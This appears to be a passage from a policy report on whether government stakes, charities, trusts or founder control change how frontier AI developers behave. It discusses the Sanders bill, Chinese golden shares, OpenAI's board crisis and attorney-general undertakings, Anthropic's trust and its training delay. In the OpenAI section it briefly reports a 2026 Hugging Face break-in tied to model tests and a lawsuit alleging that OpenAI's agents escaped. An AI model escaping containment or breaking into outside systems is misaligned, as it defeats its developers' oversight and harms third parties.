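Supporters of public ownership reply that the body holding the shares can be separate from the body enforcing the rules. According to Avi-Yonah, Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, the law professors whose work inspired the Sanders bill, argue that a fund created by Congress would be more transparent than the Intel deal and subject to rules on conflicts of interest. The bill would bar commissioners from owning shares in AI companies, and from working for one within five years of leaving. The president could remove them only for neglect, inefficiency or misconduct.

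Those rules deal with commissioners who might enrich themselves. They don't remove the conflict between the public's interest in safe models and its interest in valuable shares, and the bill makes one commission responsible for both public safety and solvency. The protection against dismissal may not last, because the Supreme Court has struck down similar protection for the heads of some federal agencies.

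After the 2008 financial crisis, a separate company, UK Financial Investments, managed the British government's majority stake in the Royal Bank of Scotland at arm's length so that ministers would not run the bank. The company kept ministers out of routine lending decisions, but politicians still influenced the chief executive's pay, which voters cared about. In January 2012 the chief executive, Stephen Hester, gave up a bonus of almost £1 million after weeks of political pressure.

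The telephone study suggests that independence helps, so an arm's-length fund is better than letting the Commerce Department both hold the shares and test the models. But the fund would have little effect on safety. If it stays out of management to avoid a conflict, it won't delay a release, and if it votes for delays, it becomes a second regulator that has to weigh the cost to its own portfolio each time. A government that wants both money and safety would do better to have the fund hold non-voting shares and give the power over releases to an agency that has no financial interest in them.

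### Sharing wealth and changing conduct

In *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy*, Wilkins and Tucker (2026) defend government stakes against critics who, in their view, overlook the "civic dividends". Sanders argues that the public deserves part of the proceeds because AI companies built their models on humanity's collective knowledge. A stake also has an advantage over a tax on profits because it can gain value even while a company reports losses, as several AI developers have for years.

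The money could be slow to arrive. One expert quoted in Semafor's *Trump advisers weigh structure of AI stakes* expected no normal dividends from AI companies "for a very long time". Avi-Yonah notes that without dividends, the government would have to sell shares to raise cash, which would shrink its stake. The Sanders bill provides for annual payments worth 5% of the fund, about $350 billion, but under its terms no payment shall require a sale, so it is unclear where the money for the first few years would come from.

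Congress could share AI wealth through non-voting shares or an ordinary tax, and leave the companies' conduct to regulators. The economic case for public equity is therefore a poor argument for government directors. Sanders makes a separate argument for them, that a few very rich people should not decide the future of AI without any democratic say. That is a reasonable objection to how the companies are run now, but a licensing law passed by Congress would also give the public a say.

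David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, warned that nationalisation would speed up a "corporate-government fusion", Ma reports. Sacks feared that officials with direct control over AI could use it to monitor Americans, rewrite history and punish people with the wrong opinions. This is a serious objection to state control of AI, whichever party is in power. It is a weak objection to a 5% non-voting stake, which would give officials no new way to control what a chatbot writes. A government can also misuse regulation for the same purposes, as the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic suggests.

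The American Action Forum is more concerned about innovation. It expects a government shareholder to favour its own companies when awarding contracts and to support rules that keep out new competitors. Something similar has already begun in other industries, where federal departments have promised to use state power to raise the value of their investments, according to Sandler's *State Capitalism in America*. The think tank goes too far when it describes common ownership of competitors as generally illegal, since index funds routinely own shares in competing companies. The law it cites bans the same person from sitting on two competitors' boards.

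### Full nationalisation

The security expert Bruce Schneier and the journalist Spencer Ackerman have argued for nationalising AI outright. Schneier had earlier advocated public AI, meaning models that public institutions build as an alternative to private ones. This would not require the state to take over any company.

Nationalisation has one real advantage over any smaller stake, which is full control. A state that owned all the American developers could stop them racing one another, and could cancel a training run without persuading other shareholders or defending the decision in court. Their researchers could share safety findings that the companies now keep secret. If a model might cause a catastrophe, it is also hard to justify letting a private chief executive decide whether the risk is worth taking.

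But the American developers would still face Chinese competition, and a government worried about China might push them to go faster. Nationalisation would also put the most capable models under the officials who command the police and the armed forces. A private developer can refuse a government's demand and sue, as Anthropic did in 2026. Nobody inside a state-owned developer would have that option, so Congress and the courts would have to restrain the government. The record of state-owned weapons plants suggests that Congress and the courts can take decades to act.

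Nationalisation makes most sense when a technology is so dangerous that no private company should be allowed to work on it. Even then, a ban or a long pause might deal with the danger without government ownership.

### China's special shares

China has more experience than any other country of holding tiny stakes in technology companies for control. In 2021 a state-backed company paid 2 million yuan, about $300,000, for 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary. It gained one of three board seats and appointed a government official to it. Weibo, a social network, has told investors that the state-backed holder of 1% of one of its subsidiaries can appoint a director and veto certain decisions about content. These stakes, often called special management shares, work like golden shares. The state would earn almost nothing from them, so they are not a way to share wealth.

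It is hard to show that the stakes changed what the companies did, because China's regulators already had enormous power over them. In April 2018, three years before the state bought its stake in ByteDance, regulators ordered the company to permanently close a popular joke app. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, publicly apologised and promised to increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. A state director may make such orders less necessary by raising officials' objections earlier, but that would happen in private board meetings, and outsiders have no good way to measure it.

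Ant Group, the payments company founded by Jack Ma, changed far more, mostly because of regulation. In November 2020, after Ma criticised financial regulators in a speech, the authorities stopped Ant's $37 billion share sale two days before trading was due to begin. They ordered it to reorganise as a financial holding company under the central bank's supervision. In 2023 Ma gave up control, cutting his share of the votes from more than 50% to about 6%, and regulators fined the group about $1 billion. A company owned by the city of Hangzhou took 10% of Ant's consumer lending business, but only after regulators had forced most of the changes.

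The Chinese government steers AI companies with similar tools. Since August 2023, companies have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering many chatbots to the public. Officials also influence which chips developers use. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek, then owned mainly by its founder, to train its next model on Huawei's chips instead of Nvidia's. The training kept failing, so DeepSeek went back to Nvidia's chips for that stage, and the model was late. The government had changed the training plans of a company it didn't own, but it didn't get the result it wanted.

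State money is common among younger Chinese AI companies. Among those with both government and private venture capital, 71% had received the government's money first, according to a study cited by the Congressional Research Service. The government's investments often came with some decision-making rights. Early state money may attract private investors by signalling official support, or it may go to companies that private investors would have chosen anyway.

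Companies tend to be wary of government investors. In an experiment for *Investing with the Government* (2024), the economists Emanuele Colonnelli, Bo Li and Ernest Liu asked Chinese venture capital and private equity firms to rate invented profiles of potential investors. The firms knew that their answers would affect which real investors they were introduced to. On average they disliked investors with government ties, apparently mainly because they feared political interference. The best-performing firms disliked them most, while firms that the state already owned didn't mind. An AI developer that needed chips or permits might value a state investor more than these investment firms did.

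American companies have some of the same worries. When Intel disclosed the government's stake in 2025, it warned its other shareholders that the stake could hurt its business abroad, where it made 76% of its sales, and might limit its ability to win future grants. Intel accepted the deal anyway because it was struggling. If a scheme for AI developers were voluntary, the strongest companies could likewise decline, and the most willing could be those hoping for a rescue or a favour in return.

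## How much do private owners and company charters matter?

The private owners of the leading AI companies have arranged control in very different ways, so if ownership shapes conduct, the companies should already behave differently from one another. A charity controls OpenAI, a trust elects most of Anthropic's directors, and Meta and SpaceX each have one man who can outvote everyone else. Some of these arrangements let leaders put safety ahead of profit, but no developer is known to have used that freedom to give up much of its competitive position. So far, conduct seems to have depended more on the companies' leaders than on their charters.

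### The board that fired Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI's charity dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal right to do so because the charity controlled the company and the company's investors had no vote. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board.

The board's position collapsed over the weekend. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and anyone who followed him, and nearly all of OpenAI's 770 or so employees signed a letter threatening to leave. Many also had money at stake in a planned sale of staff shares that valued the company at about $86 billion. Late on 21 November OpenAI announced Altman's return, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, counts this episode as the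 first of three brakes on AI companies, followed by Washington's interventions in June 2026 and the companies' own talk of a slowdown that September.

In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the directors had formal authority and the staff had much of the real authority. But the crisis is a poor test of whether a charter can put safety before profit. A law firm's review concluded that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about safety or the pace of development. The directors never gave the staff a convincing explanation either. Employees who would resign over the firing of a popular chief executive might accept a two-week delay to a model, so a board may find a narrow power to delay easier to use than the power to fire.

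### What two attorneys general obtained from OpenAI

OpenAI's investors wanted it to become a more conventional company. Investors in a 2024 funding round could ask for their money back if OpenAI didn't restructure within two years, and SoftBank said that a later investment of up to $40 billion could shrink to $20 billion. In December 2024 OpenAI published a plan that would have ended the charity's control of the company.

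Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, had begun a review that October. Under Delaware law she represents a charity's beneficiaries, who in this case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The department credits "engagement and prompting" by Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, for OpenAI's decision in May 2025 to leave the charity in control. Elon Musk and former employees were also fighting the plan, so the attorneys general may not deserve all the credit, but OpenAI had most to fear from them because they could ask a court to block the plan.

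Investors still got much of what they wanted. The restructuring removed the old cap on their returns. Fortune (2025) reported that Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's research methods until 2030 or until OpenAI verifiably achieves artificial general intelligence, whichever comes first, and that OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services.

The two states obtained a set of commitments in return for not objecting. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) is the most detailed version.

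| Undertaking | Could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|
| On safety and security, the company's directors consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns | Hardly, because it concerns their reasons |
| The charity's safety committee can halt a release, even one that OpenAI's own risk thresholds allow | The power, yes; whether the committee should have used it, rarely |
| The committee's chair stays off the company's board but can attend its meetings | Yes |
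| Within a year, a second director of the charity also stays off the company's board | Yes |
| California gets 21 days' notice before the charity agrees to a change of control or mission | Yes |
| Senior managers are available to meet Bonta's office every quarter | Yes |

The promise about directors' reasons is the most ambitious and the hardest to enforce. If OpenAI's directors were deciding whether to bring a release forward from the 15th to the 1st, they could not consider the sales lost to a competitor. But OpenAI's mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone, and a director could sincerely argue that this requires staying ahead of less careful companies. On paper, the rule is still stricter than Anthropic's, under which directors balance safety against shareholders' returns.

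The undertakings are regulation that works through a company's ownership structure. Neither state owns a share in OpenAI, but together they settled who appoints its directors and what those directors may take into account, and a San Francisco court can hear disputes under the California agreement. The states had this authority only because OpenAI began as a charity, so they could not have demanded the same from Meta. The 21-day notice is also only a warning. If the charity decided to give up its special share, Bonta would have three weeks to find a legal ground for stopping it. Some of the terms serve California more than safety, such as the promise to keep OpenAI's headquarters in the state.

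Critics doubt that the charity will use its powers. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called its control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). That overlooks the charity's attempt to do so in November 2023, but the attempt failed and did little to show that the charity has power. A year after the deal, *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the undertakings, found that OpenAI had met the minimum requirements for charity control "but not the intent". Nine of the charity's 11 directors also sat on the company's board.

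The safety committee has authority over how OpenAI develops models as well as how it releases them, including the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in in July 2026. The undertakings had been in force for nearly nine months by then and did not prevent it. Delaware has since served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena, according to *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (Baker, 2026).

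California sued both the charity and the company in November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, and that it ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that its agents had escaped. The complaint relies on the state's general laws against unfair competition and public nuisance. An injunction, if granted, could change how OpenAI tests models, which the quarterly meetings evidently hadn't changed enough.

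### Who can outvote Anthropic's trust?

Anthropic's founders designed the Long-Term Benefit Trust so that people with no financial interest in the company would choose most of its directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), published in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance by the lawyers who drafted the trust, describes an attempt to "fine-tune the levers of corporate governance".

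Anthropic's flotation reduced investors' influence over the company, although selling shares to the public usually increases it. Before the flotation, ordinary shareholders elected two of the seven directors, investors with preferred shares elected one, and the trust elected four (loops, 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure*). Since November, the founders' special share has decided the three seats that shareholders used to fill. Lichtenberg notes that this share disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it, and that it votes in line with the public's shares if most of the founders can't agree.

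The trust's majority is less secure than its four seats out of seven suggest. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, a board committee can reject the trust's choice for one of those seats, or its decision to remove that director without cause, and put the question to an employee vote. Because the founders decide three seats, this seat determines who has the majority. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. In a dispute like OpenAI's in 2023, employees with valuable shares might well side with the founders.

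The trust has also been slow to fill its board seats. One of its directors resigned in May 2026, and the board still had a vacancy in late October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by shareholders, and the pre-flotation charter let the chief executive break a tie. Mowshowitz thinks the trustees look more like a good governance body than an AI safety body. They include former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke and the head of a global health charity. Such people may be well suited to standing up to a chief executive, but they would probably need technical advice to know when to do it.

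Before Anthropic went public, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that shareholders could apparently overrule or abolish the trust, on terms that Anthropic had not published. The founders now hold 50.1% of the general vote, which makes it much harder for outside investors to do this but leaves the trust more dependent on the founders' goodwill.

Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation adds little enforcement. It protects directors who accept lower profits for safety. But if directors neglect safety, only shareholders can sue them, and in a listed company those shareholders must own about $2 million of stock.

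### Founder control at Meta and SpaceX

Mark Zuckerberg's shares give him about 61% of Meta's votes, though he owns less than a sixth of the company. Outside shareholders have repeatedly backed proposals to end this arrangement and lost. A founder with that much power can ignore investors as easily as any trust can. In October 2022 the investment firm Altimeter urged Meta to limit its spending on virtual reality to $5 billion a year. The division responsible lost more than $15 billion in each of the next two years.

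Shareholders could not stop Zuckerberg from spending freely on safety and accepting a later release date. Founder control therefore removes one obstacle to careful conduct, but it does not give the founder a reason to be careful.

It also makes promises easy to withdraw. Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a public benefit corporation, but by May 2024 it had dropped that status without announcing the change. By contrast, OpenAI would have to notify California before changing its mission, and its charity would have to agree.

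### Anthropic's six-week delay

The best recent evidence for voluntary restraint is Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining (the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data) for its next model. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced the delay on 30 November 2026. Anthropic had postponed the start by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said the company wanted to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. He said that no incident had prompted the decision, and he called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

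The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland considers this slightly too low (*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, 2026). The estimate is small mainly because the rest of Anthropic's research continues, so the company can start the January run with better methods than it had in November.

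Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Lifland's group estimates that keeping to this as AI took over more of the research would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all office work by about four. Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Both forecasts are uncertain, but in both the wait matters more than the pause in pretraining. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, dismisses even the wait as hopelessly inadequate.

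The length of the delay is an incomplete measure of the pause, because Anthropic said its purpose was to improve security and alignment. Six weeks of work on protecting model weights could matter a great deal if it prevented a theft, but outsiders can't yet tell whether it achieved anything. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic had simply finished a round of pretraining and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would expose a fake pause. The evaluators now working inside Anthropic might be able to settle the question, if the company lets them publish the answer.

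It is also unclear how much Anthropic's structure contributed to the delay. No public evidence shows that the trust asked for it. An earlier delay suggests that the company's leaders were responsible. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic had held back the first version of Claude for roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was. OpenAI launched ChatGPT during that period, so Anthropic may have lost a large commercial lead by waiting. Anthropic released Claude in March 2023, two months before it created the special shares that gave the trust its power.

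### What the AI Safety Index can and can't separate

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, publishes an AI Safety Index in which outside experts grade companies on matters such as risk assessment, safety frameworks and openness. The two editions from 2025 gave these overall grades:

| Developer | Who controls it | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
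| Anthropic | A trust and the founders | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | A charity | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, where two founders dominate the vote | C− | C |
| xAI | Elon Musk | D | D |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | D | D |

The two companies with unusual charters received the highest grades. But these grades predate the break-ins of 2026 and Anthropic's flotation, and they are based largely on what companies publish or tell the institute. The index also includes legal structure in the governance grade, so a charter can raise a company's score without changing anything else the company does.

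Google DeepMind is the strongest evidence against the idea that voting control explains the grades. Alphabet's founders hold the same kind of shares as Zuckerberg, yet Google DeepMind scored much better than Meta. Something else must account for the gap, such as the people in charge or Google's longer history of safety research.

Five companies are too few to show which factors explain their grades. A standard statistical model based on ownership, leadership, size and position in the race would have five adjustable numbers, one for each factor and one for the starting level. Five adjustable numbers can normally fit five grades perfectly, even if the grades are random, so the fit would not show that any of these factors matters.

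Founders' beliefs could explain both a company's charter and its conduct. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with its approach to safety, and then designed a trust that suited their views. Following one company after its structure changed would be more informative, but the changes at OpenAI and Anthropic coincided with much faster growth, closer attention from Washington and stronger models.

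### Profit, competition and the charter

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) makes the strongest case that a well-governed company can improve the whole industry. He writes that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He is hardly a neutral witness, but this effect is plausible because researchers are scarce. It should be strongest for practices that require little sacrifice, and much weaker for a delay that could make a company lose the race.

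Investors have not always punished restraint. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the delay, according to a later article by Parekh that cites Reuters. But many things can move a share price in one morning, and investors may simply have agreed that a six-week delay would cost very little.

The opposite view is that competition and the need for money eventually override any charter. Anthropic's finances show how this could happen without a hostile vote. Zinner reports that it has promised to spend about $900 billion over many years, nearly all of it on computing, with $70.7 billion due in the 12 months from the end of September. Its revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion, according to Mowshowitz, or about $67 billion a year at that rate. The flotation brought in roughly $117 billion, so the company can easily afford six weeks without new models.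 A year would be much harder to afford if customers left for a competitor while the bills kept arriving.

OpenAI's charity faces a milder form of the same pressure because it holds a large number of OpenAI's shares. It has pledged $25 billion for health and AI safety, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). Its directors would have less to give away if they damaged the company's value.

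The evidence partly supports both views. Charters protect leaders who want to be careful from their own shareholders, and the first Claude suggests that such leaders will sometimes make real sacrifices. But a charter can't stop another company from releasing first. Mowshowitz interpreted Anthropic's October prospectus to mean that the company would not slow down alone, and that it would lose to its competitors if it failed to use AI to improve its own AI. Anthropic went a little further with its November delay, adopting a 14-day wait for itself while asking for a law that would make everyone wait 60 to 90 days. The difference is a rough measure of how much restraint Anthropic thinks it can manage alone.
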